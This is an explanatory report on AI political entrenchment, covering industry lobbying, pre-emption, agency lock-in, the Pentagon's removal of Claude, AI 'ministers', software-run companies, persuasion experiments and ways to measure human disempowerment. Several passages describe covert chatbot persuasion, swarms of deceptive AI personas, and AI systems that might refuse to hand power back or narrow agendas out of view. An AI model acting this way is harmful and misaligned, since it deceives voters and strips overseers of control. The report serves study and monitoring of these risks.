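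Money spent on a safe seat does little to decide who holds it, but it may get the donor a meeting with the person who does. The evidence that the resulting goodwill influences votes in Congress is weak so far. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI. Byron Donalds, whom the group supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state rules that its funders oppose.

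### Lobbying after a lost election

Leading the Future's largest investment in a competitive general election was in Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million on her, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

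An industry whose preferred candidates lose can still get much of what it wants from the winners. A federal law normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes to end debate in the Senate and the president's signature, so opponents have several chances to stop it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would therefore need four Republican senators to pass a contested AI bill, and another seven to override a veto in the Senate.

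Companies can also influence policy without paying for campaigns. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, did not have its own political action committee when the Los Angeles Times surveyed the industry's spending in February. Yet in December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let it sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lobbying may not have caused the decision, since officials may have supported it for their own reasons, but a study of AI's political influence that counted only election spending would miss this kind of lobbying.

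Some pressure comes through lawsuits. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

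### The fight over federal pre-emption

Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is the part of the industry's programme most likely to produce entrenchment, because it would move decisions about AI from fifty state legislatures to Congress, where it is very hard to pass anything. A state can now respond to a new danger with a majority vote in its own legislature. If Congress limited how strict state laws could be, 41 senators could keep that limit in place long after most voters wanted it changed.

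Supporters of pre-emption have not yet passed such a law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

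The industry's case for federal pre-emption of state AI laws is mostly about cost and consistency. At a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the trade association head Matt Schruers pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do so. He argued that small companies have the most trouble with contradictions like this. That complaint is more convincing than his association's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of which is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

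Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. He called three years "a lifetime in AI" and worried about even a freeze of that length on state laws.

The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill would let a federal official restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. In exchange, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in that area.

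In November, after the election, Trahan proposed changing the trade so that the federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte, whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, had not agreed by 1 December. Whether the federal rules are a minimum or a maximum matters more for entrenchment than how strict they are at first. States could improve on a weak minimum, but even a strong maximum could become outdated while Congress was unable to agree on a replacement.

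Leading the Future can help block strict federal regulation, but it also needs a federal law to override state laws. The difficulty of passing such a law works against the group, because the state laws remain if Congress does nothing.

### How an agency comes to need one supplier

An agency can come to depend on a supplier even if no company has lobbied it, as its procedures, staff and other software adapt to the supplier's product. Its data can also make it harder to switch suppliers, since staff may put records into the form that a particular AI system handles best. If the supplier has trained a version of its model on the agency's cases, the agency may own the records but have no right to take the trained model elsewhere.

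An agency loses skills more slowly, as employees who once did the work by hand retire or move to other jobs and managers have little reason to replace them. After a few years, the agency may need the current supplier's help even to describe what a replacement product would have to do.

Together, these make up the switching cost, the one-time cost of moving to a competitor. Suppose it is $30 million and the contract lasts three years. The current supplier can then charge up to $10 million a year more than an equally good rival before the agency would save money by leaving. Switching becomes more expensive with each renewal that adds records and reduces the number of experienced staff.

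Classified work further limits the government's choice of suppliers, because they need employees with security clearances and computer systems approved for classified data. Approval can take many months, so a competitor with a better product may be unable to offer it when the contract comes up for renewal.

Officials who cannot run their agency without a company's products have a reason to oppose any law that might bankrupt the company or drive it abroad, so the supplier can influence policy without asking for anything. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch 2025) goes further and argues that once AI is part of how states carry out their basic functions, withdrawing it becomes more and more difficult and law loses control over the technology. The article quotes an executive at the software company Palantir who said in 2021 that the company's mission was to become "the US government's central operating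 system". However, the article is legal theory, and a supplier's stated ambition is weak evidence that the government cannot stop using its products.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In 2026, the US Defense Department tried to remove Anthropic, a supplier it had come to rely on. In July 2025, it had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

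On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave the armed forces six months to stop using its products. They had not finished phasing them out when the deadline passed at the end of August. El Colombiano's *El Pentágono dejó de utilizar las herramientas de Anthropic como Claude*, drawing on the BBC, attributes the delay to how closely Claude was integrated with the Maven Smart System, a platform that organises military intelligence. Analysts used Maven to find satellite and drone images, which they could then pass to Claude. During the dispute, military staff kept using Claude for intelligence work and operations against Iran.

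Sources cited in Kurir's *AI kompanija rekla „ne“ Pentagonu* said Claude was still present in some systems in late September. The department confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but it has not officially explained the delay. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, warned that AI built deeply into existing systems can be much harder to replace than it looks from outside.

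MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic in August over wider government restrictions, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain designation by two votes to one in September. The Defense Department can therefore continue to exclude Claude.

The move took about seven months instead of six. The delay was awkward for a government that had called the product a security risk, but it was far from entrenchment. The move also counts against Veitch's strongest claims, since ordinary legal powers were enough to remove an advanced AI system from military use. Few other customers could have done the same. The Pentagon had an enormous budget, a minister determined to leave and three large competitors ready to take over the work, while a city welfare office might have none of these.

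The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with other AI companies, which made it less dependent on Anthropic but not necessarily on AI companies as a group. Maven, which Palantir runs, would probably be harder to remove than any single model connected to it.

People who worry about corporate power could reasonably disagree about who was overreaching. Anthropic was a private company trying to limit how an elected government used its armed forces. The government was using a security designation against an American company that had refused its terms, and Anthropic called this unlawful retaliation. A supplier that the government could not replace would have had much more leverage in this dispute, whether it was protecting citizens from surveillance or its own profits.

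### How the tobacco industry lost its hold

Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, says in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that the AI industry is following the methods of the oil and pharmaceutical industries. The tobacco industry is a more useful comparison because its political power lasted for decades and then declined.

In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress responded the next year with a law that required a mild warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring a different one. A second law, signed in 1970, banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television but stopped states from restricting other cigarette advertising on health grounds. This pre-emption of state law protected the industry while Congress appeared to be regulating it.

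Smokers who sued tobacco companies lost almost every case for four decades, partly because jurors thought the smokers had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi sued for the money it had spent on treating sick smokers, a claim that avoided this objection because the state was the plaintiff. That year, leaked documents from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson revealed that its executives had privately called nicotine addictive three decades earlier. Other states followed, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and close their main lobbying organisation.

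Tobacco companies could still win in Congress when public opinion was strongly against them and the share of adults who smoked had fallen from about 42% in 1965 to 24%. In June 1998, a national tobacco bill fell three votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate, after the industry had spent about $40 million on advertising against it. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes until 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking.

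Falling sales, leaked evidence and lawsuits by state governments with their own reasons to sue weakened the tobacco industry. The states could act because federal law had left them some room. A pre-emption law that barred states from suing AI companies, as well as from regulating AI, would block the approach that eventually worked against tobacco.

The tobacco settlement also gave states a financial interest in keeping cigarette manufacturers solvent, because the companies' payments to them rose and fell with cigarette sales. When an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond in 2003 before it could appeal a verdict, many state attorneys general asked for a smaller one, because a bankruptcy might have stopped the payments. Governments that relied on an AI company for their daily work as well as for tax revenue would have more to lose from its collapse.

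### Is public hostility evidence against entrenchment?

In 2026, two-thirds of American voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be more afraid of voters on this issue than of pro-AI spending.

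The AI industry's money appears to have become a liability in some races, and the most important federal bill moved away from the industry's position within weeks of the vote. An industry with entrenched power over elections should have been able to prevent at least some of this. These outcomes are good evidence that the industry had not captured the electorate or bought a safe majority in Congress by November 2026.

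It is much weaker evidence about the future. Much of the anger concerned data centres, which people can see and which they fear will raise their electricity bills. Few voters will follow a dispute over whether a federal rule sets a minimum or a maximum, and fewer still will notice when a benefits office renews its software contract. Hostility may also fade if AI brings higher incomes or better medicine, but a law passed in the meantime would stay in force.

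The history of tobacco suggests a better test of industry influence than polls. Influence is easiest to detect when most people want a change that a company opposes, because public support then can't explain the company's success. The new Congress will provide such a test from January 2027. If it passes no AI safety law by 2029, entrenched industry influence could be the reason, but so could a presidential veto or a dispute between committees. Researchers would need to know which provisions the companies fought, who removed them, and whether the agencies enforcing the remaining provisions could still operate without the companies' products.

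## AI systems as candidates, officials, legal persons and persuaders

In a few places, people have presented AI systems as politicians. Albania has an AI "minister", a Danish party has a chatbot as its leader, and a Japanese party says it leaves its policies to AI. In each case, humans still hold the legal power.

| | Diella | Synthetic Party | AI Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and start | Albania, January 2025 | Denmark, May 2022 | Japan, March 2019 |
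| Legal status of the AI | Software without legal personality | None; the chatbot leads the party in name only | None; the candidates are human |
| Who decides | The prime minister and a state agency | The party's founder and fellow artists | The party's members and candidates |
| Election results | Has never stood | Missed the 2022 ballot | One town councillor, elected in 2024 |
| Recent state | Keeps its title while officials develop its procurement role | Art and research project | About 30 members |

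### Albania's AI minister

Diella began as a chatbot that helped people find services on e-Albania, the government's website. Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made Diella minister of state for AI and promised that public tenders would be completely free of corruption. Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins" and argues that software has no friends to favour.

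Diella's ministerial title came with very little power. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that it has no staff, budget or building of its own. A year after the appointment, the head of the Public Procurement Agency said the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Rama said the government was not handing over final decisions, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026).

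Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* adds that AKSHI answers directly to Rama, who has called Diella his daughter and "very loyal" to her father. If Diella did come to judge tenders, this would be a problem because the head of the government awarding the contracts would also control the agency that could change the software.

In December 2025 prosecutors had AKSHI's director and her deputy placed under house arrest, alleging that they had rigged tenders for a criminal group. 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, notes that no court has convicted them and that Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders. The case still weakens Rama's argument, because the software gets its data and instructions from people, who do have relatives to favour.

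Opposition politicians in Albania asked whom the police would arrest if Diella, the AI minister, helped someone commit fraud. In October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition lawmakers to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that mention Diella. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), the court found that the lawmakers lacked standing and that it could not review provisions of this kind.

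The court published its reasons on 9 November. It described Diella as a platform with no legal personality, no capacity to act independently and no seat in the cabinet, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026). Using a technology cannot create, enlarge or transfer a public power, so the official who legally holds the power remains responsible for what the software does. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

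The majority also reasoned that the rules on who may serve as a minister do not apply to Diella because it is not a person. This reasoning is legally sensible, but it lets the government continue to promote Diella as an incorruptible minister without subjecting it to the checks a human minister would face.

In November Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, for procurement. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports his promise that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand. That promise matters more than either system's title. A losing bidder who can read the whole file can show that the software made a mistake, and officials who still know how to evaluate bids can work without it. For now, the government could drop Diella with some embarrassment, but if Albania lost both safeguards, the system could become as hard to remove as any other software an agency depends on.

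### Parties that say AI is in charge

Asker Bryld Staunæs, an artist and philosopher, founded Denmark's Synthetic Party, headed by a chatbot called Leader Lars. The party derived its programme from texts that Danish fringe parties had published since 1970, and aims to represent the roughly 20% of Danes who do not vote. It needed about 20,000 signatures to stand in the November 2022 parliamentary election but had 11 a few weeks beforehand, and it did not reach the ballot. In 2025 it held a summit of AI parties at an art gallery in Aarhus, where the people behind the parties signed a joint resolution.

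The claim to represent non-voters is hard to test. Non-voters who dislike what Leader Lars says cannot vote it out, and Staunæs and his collaborators can rewrite it whenever they like.

Japan's AI Party has run human candidates in elections. One of them, Tsukasa Yuji, won a seat on the town assembly of Kosaka, in northern Japan, in March 2024. A candidate standing as "AI Mayor" came 17th out of 56 in that year's election for governor of Tokyo, and both of the party's candidates in March 2025 lost. The party says it entrusts all policymaking to AI, but a councillor casts the vote and can lawfully ignore the software.

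A politician who always followed a chatbot would give power to whoever supplies it. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC help him govern. OpenAI, whose model Miller was using, cut off his access and said he had broken its rules. If Miller had won and kept his promise, the same decision could have disrupted the city's government.

### Why legal personality matters

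None of these AI systems can own anything. A legal person is a human or an entity that can hold rights and duties in its own name, which usually includes owning property, signing contracts and suing. Companies and universities are legal persons, so a legislature could give AI systems the same status without deciding whether they have feelings. It could also refuse them that status even if they had feelings.

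Legal personality matters for entrenchment because a legal person need not die or retire. When a wealthy political donor dies, the heirs may divide the fortune, pay tax on it and support different causes. Suppose a company holds $10 million, earns 4% a year above inflation and spends nothing. After a century it would have about $505 million in today's money. It could then spend $20 million a year indefinitely on lawsuits, lobbying and, where the law allows, election campaigns.

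Foundations can already last for centuries, but each new group of trustees can reinterpret the founder's wishes. Software could apply those wishes without turnover, if its own goals did not drift.

### Companies with no human members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that US company law might already let software run a company with no human members. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a type of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules.

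A founder sets up a single-member LLC. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides, transfers money to the company, and then resigns. The company keeps its property and legal rights and must still follow the program under the agreement, so the program controls a legal person without being one.

The main obstacle is a rule in the model statute that many states have adopted, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. He also described a way around it, in which two LLCs become each other's only member, so that each would have a member but no human would own either.

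Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted much of this in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. Criminals could use such companies, and the threat of prison cannot deter software. LoPucki also doubted that states would close the loophole, because they compete for company registrations. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes and did not think they allowed such a company.

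No court appears to have settled the question. Even if Bayern is right about the statutes, the company would have trouble opening an American bank account, because banks generally have to identify a human who controls the company first, and this one would have nobody to name. A court could also order the company to dissolve, but someone would first have to notice it and bring a case.

A founder could avoid most of these problems by keeping one human member who agreed to approve everything the software proposed. Legally, this would be an ordinary company. It would be less secure than Bayern's version, since the human could change her mind, but much easier to set up.

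Several states have tried to rule out AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. Neither law clearly prevents Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is a company, and both states already recognise companies. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, comes closer because it would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. However, it would still allow a human director to follow an AI system's advice on every question.

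Laws on public office have a similar gap, because they do not limit how much an elected human may rely on AI. They usually exclude software from candidacy without mentioning it, by requiring candidates to be citizens or registered voters. Wyoming's secretary of state objected to VIC's candidacy on this basis.

### AI against expert persuaders

An AI system can talk to voters without holding office or being a legal person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Their four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations.

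In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI system or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic, and the figures below are changes relative to that group.

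| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

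The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching produced no statistically significant improvement.

AI's advantage over coached debaters seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead disappeared. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

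The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner gave them false information. A campaign that cared only about winning would therefore have little reason to use a more truthful model.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers increased it by 7p. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. However, the conversations that change attitudes most are not necessarily the ones that get people to act.

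Other experiments have had similar results. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

If models differ this much, campaigns with access to the best one will have an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that model suppliers could gain power even if everyone had equal access, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents.

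### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers paid participants in these experiments to take part in a conversation, but most voters can ignore a chatbot that lectures them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could influence people without their noticing.

The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. People in the covert group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The comparison group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

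Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a yes-or-no question about the policy by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer measure of attitudes, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation 0.36. If the groups were about the same size, each had around 1,000 people, and an effect as small as 0.034 would be hard to distinguish from no effect.

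Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is good evidence that an AI company could not easily change its users' politics by inserting arguments into everyday chats. It is less reassuring about users who ask a chatbot how to vote, because they have started the political conversation themselves and the company would only have to hide the slant in its answers.

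A 1-point effect could also matter if it were real and widespread. Among 50 million voters who used the same chatbot, it would amount to 500,000 people. Rival chatbots pushing in other directions would reduce the total, which is one reason the number of companies in the market matters.

### What happens in real campaigns

Some candidates in the 2026 US midterms used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm had sent over 3 million messages, about 1% of which led to conversations (roughly 35,000).

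In an experiment before the 2024 presidential election, about one in 25 American participants changed their voting intention after talking to a partisan chatbot, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). At that rate, the firm's 35,000 conversations would change roughly 1,400 intentions. About a third of the persuasive effect in the United States remained after a month, which would leave fewer than 500. Even that may be too high, since the firm probably used some of the conversations only to ask voters what they cared about.

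People may also resent attempts to persuade them. In surveys in the United States and Britain, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people considered political outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it aimed to persuade them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's superhuman persuasion in experiments has not carried over to politics, where there is no evidence of similar effects. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, more cautiously expects that turning this ability into real influence may be difficult. The lack of visible effects counts against claims that AI is already deciding elections. But researchers can rarely see voters' private conversations with chatbots, and anyone running a covert campaign would try to avoid detection.

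### Networks of invented people

A coordinated network of AI personas could reach people who wouldn't choose to talk to a chatbot. In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues describe malicious AI swarms, networks in which each persona has a lasting identity and remembers earlier conversations. The personas can join online communities, write in different styles and adjust to how people respond, while all working towards one operator's goal.

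Unlike a single persuasive chatbot, a group of AI personas can look like a crowd. People judge which opinions are normal partly by what others around them seem to think. Someone who would dismiss a chatbot's argument for closing a local hospital might reconsider if forty apparent neighbours accepted it. The personas could also fill the web with text that later AI models are trained on, so that chatbots unconnected to the campaign repeat its claims.

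The article is a warning about what the technology makes possible and does not show that such a network has changed an election. Researchers still need to find out how many personas it takes to shift a community's opinion, how long a network can avoid detection, and what happens when opposing networks meet.

Evidence from the 2016 US election suggests caution about how much AI could sway voters. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian influence accounts on Twitter and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Those accounts could not hold thousands of individual conversations at once, however, so an AI network might have more effect.

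### From weeks to decades

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

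These figures cannot be extrapolated by assuming a constant rate of decay. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. If 40% of the effect carried over from each month to the next, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14%. The two studies used different models, but the gap suggests that most of the change disappears quickly and a small part lasts much longer. Nobody yet knows whether that part would last ten years.

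The long-run effect of repeated persuasion is just as hard to project, because it depends on how quickly the shifts in opinion fade, which a single eight-week experiment does not measure. Suppose a chatbot moves opinion by 1 point every eight weeks. If none of the effect faded, the total would reach 65 points after ten years. If half of the accumulated shift faded between one eight-week period and the next, the total would never exceed 2 points. If a tenth faded, it would approach 10.

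Over decades, rivals would use AI to argue back, companies would replace their models, and voters might learn to distrust AI. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that AI could strengthen them. If that pattern held, AI would be better at weakening opinions than at entrenching them. But people who have asked AI about politics since childhood might defer to it in ways that experiments on today's adults cannot detect.

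Persuasion could still lead to entrenchment even if its effects are temporary. An effect that fades in ten months lasts long enough for a campaign to win a referendum or an election, and the winners could then pass laws or sign contracts that are hard to undo after voters return to their old opinions.

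## Measuring AI political influence over decades

There is no agreed way to measure whether AI is gaining political influence, or whether that influence is becoming permanent. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) report in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that no widely accepted metrics exist even for the broader question of how far AI is eroding people's capacity to make decisions together. A monitor would need indicators, meaning quantities it measures the same way at intervals to see whether influence is shifting. Choosing them is hard because the things that are easiest to count often have little to do with power.

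Suppose a town's planning office begins to assess building applications with AI. The number of staff who work with the software measures its use. The office relies on it heavily if a week's outage stops all decisions. The software has influence if applicants get different decisions than they would have without it. The town can no longer reverse the arrangement if the council votes to return to human assessors but cannot carry out the change.

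How much an office uses AI, how much the AI influences its decisions, and how hard the AI is to remove can vary separately. An office may rely completely on transcription software that has no influence on its decisions. A mayor who asks a chatbot once a year how to divide the budget hardly uses AI, but the chatbot may greatly influence the budget. Britain's exam-grading algorithm had great influence in 2020, but ministers quickly dropped it.

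| What the monitor wants to know | Useful indicators | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of officials using AI; AI-written text in public documents | Heavy users may still make every decision themselves |
| Reliance | Backlog after a planned outage; number of staff who can do the work by hand | The software may do only clerical work |
| Influence over decisions | Share of recommendations that officials change; faults they catch in planted cases; options that AI removes before anyone sees them | Officials also overrule a system less when it improves |
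| Loss of the ability to reverse | Time and cost of a trial switch to human staff or another supplier | A small trial may be much easier than a full switch |

### Measuring influence and the ability to reverse it

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by his employer, the American research organisation RAND, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. He cares most about how these measures change over time, because thousands of individually sensible decisions to delegate to AI could leave no human really deciding anything.

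The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests checking whether a low override rate means that officials are rubber-stamping AI decisions by sending them cases they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. If the planning office planted 20 faulty recommendations a year and its staff caught 16 in the first year but only 5 in the fourth, better software could not explain the decline. A commenter warned that this method concentrates on the failures that are easiest to anticipate. It would also miss an official who spots the fault but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or an office that takes months to act on a warning.

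Moon and Boudreaux take a more mathematical approach, based on the theory of collective choice. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question together, and minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. They propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and membership of the minimal ones.

For example, a committee of five officials that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions of three people each. If AI systems take over two of the seats, there are still ten coalitions of three, but only one consists entirely of humans. A monitor would notice the difference only by looking at the coalitions' membership.

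AI could also gain influence without a vote. If the five officials keep their seats but software cuts 40 proposals to a shortlist of three, a count of votes on the shortlist would still indicate full human control. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and Boudreaux considers it the subtlest of their mechanisms because people never learn about the options they lost. A monitor could check for it by giving the committee a random sample of rejected proposals and recording how often the committee would have chosen one.

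In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. This describes a human dictatorship as well as rule by AI, and it does not show that the arrangement is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a claim of permanent disempowerment must also explain why the means of correction would fail. Boudreaux offers three explanations: AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing deeply embedded software might cost too much.

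Organisations can already measure whether they have the skills to return decisions to people, and how much time and money that would take. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could make this change, which requires keeping the necessary expertise. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026 provides a rare measurement from a real case. It took about seven months, although this was a change of supplier rather than a return to human work.

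### Why a single score would mislead

A single number would hide which of the four things had changed, though it would be easier to publish. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which models a person taking advice from an AI system, compares several formal measures of power. The soundest ordering it considers is partial, meaning that many pairs of situations cannot be ranked, so it cannot by itself support a single index or a threshold. Governments are hard to rank for the same reason. One might be able to change AI suppliers within weeks but accept almost every recommendation, while another might question everything but have no alternative supplier. Any score that ranks one above the other depends on a judgement about which problem is worse.

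*AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, describes a pilot index that scores 27 countries on their vulnerability to AI-assisted democratic decline. The index uses 29 indicators about AI and 88 about other matters. It groups the indicators under economic inequality, the information environment, elite defection, state capacity and polarisation. It rated Denmark least vulnerable, with a score of 86.2, and China most vulnerable, with 28.6.

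The published ranking uses the ordinary average of the five group scores, which puts New Zealand tenth. With a geometric average, which penalises uneven scores, it falls to nineteenth because of its weaker result on polarisation. A hypothetical country with four scores of 80 and one of 30 has an ordinary average of 70, so it ranks above a country that scores 69 on everything, but its geometric average is about 66, which ranks it below. Snell, Mohamed and colleagues found that their rankings were almost always robust to other choices, and they discuss this exception openly. But a government that dropped nine places would have good reason to ask whether the drop was due to its democracy or to the method of averaging.

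### AI-written text in government documents

Outsiders can rarely observe how officials use AI, but they can read what governments publish. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026), a pilot study for a July workshop, looked for traces of AI writing in 3,068 documents from ten sources, four American and six Chinese. The 864 documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely used, served as a baseline. The rest came from 2024, 2025 and 2026, up to 25 April.

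Atkinson and O'Bryan used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a document into passages, classifies each one and reports the fraction that appears to be AI-generated. A score of 0.10 for a source means the detector flagged, on average, 10% of each of its documents. They then averaged the sources in each country, giving each source equal weight.

Scores in 2021 were close to zero everywhere. By 2026, the average was 0.05 for the American sources (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11) and 0.07 for the Chinese ones (0.02 to 0.12). These intervals overlap heavily, so the difference is not good evidence that Chinese officials use AI more. Without the Chinese army's newspaper, the Chinese average would also be about 0.05.

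| Source | Documents from 2026 | 2024 score | 2026 score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, Chinese army newspaper | 100 | 0.01 | 0.14 (0.09–0.21) |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 100 | 0.02 | 0.13 (0.07–0.19) |
| Chinese science ministry | 42 | 0.03 | 0.11 (0.02–0.21) |
| *Military Review*, US Army journal | 35 | 0.01 | 0.10 (0.04–0.17) |
| DARPA, US defence research agency | 13 | 0.00 | 0.08 (0.00–0.20) |
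| Chinese official policy commentary | 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 (0.00–0.02) |
| Chinese State Council documents | 19 | 0.00 | 0.01 (0.00–0.02) |
| US Federal Register | 86 | 0.00 | 0.01 (0.00–0.03) |
| Other Chinese ministries | 65 | 0.00 | 0.00 (0.00–0.01) |
| White House science office | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |

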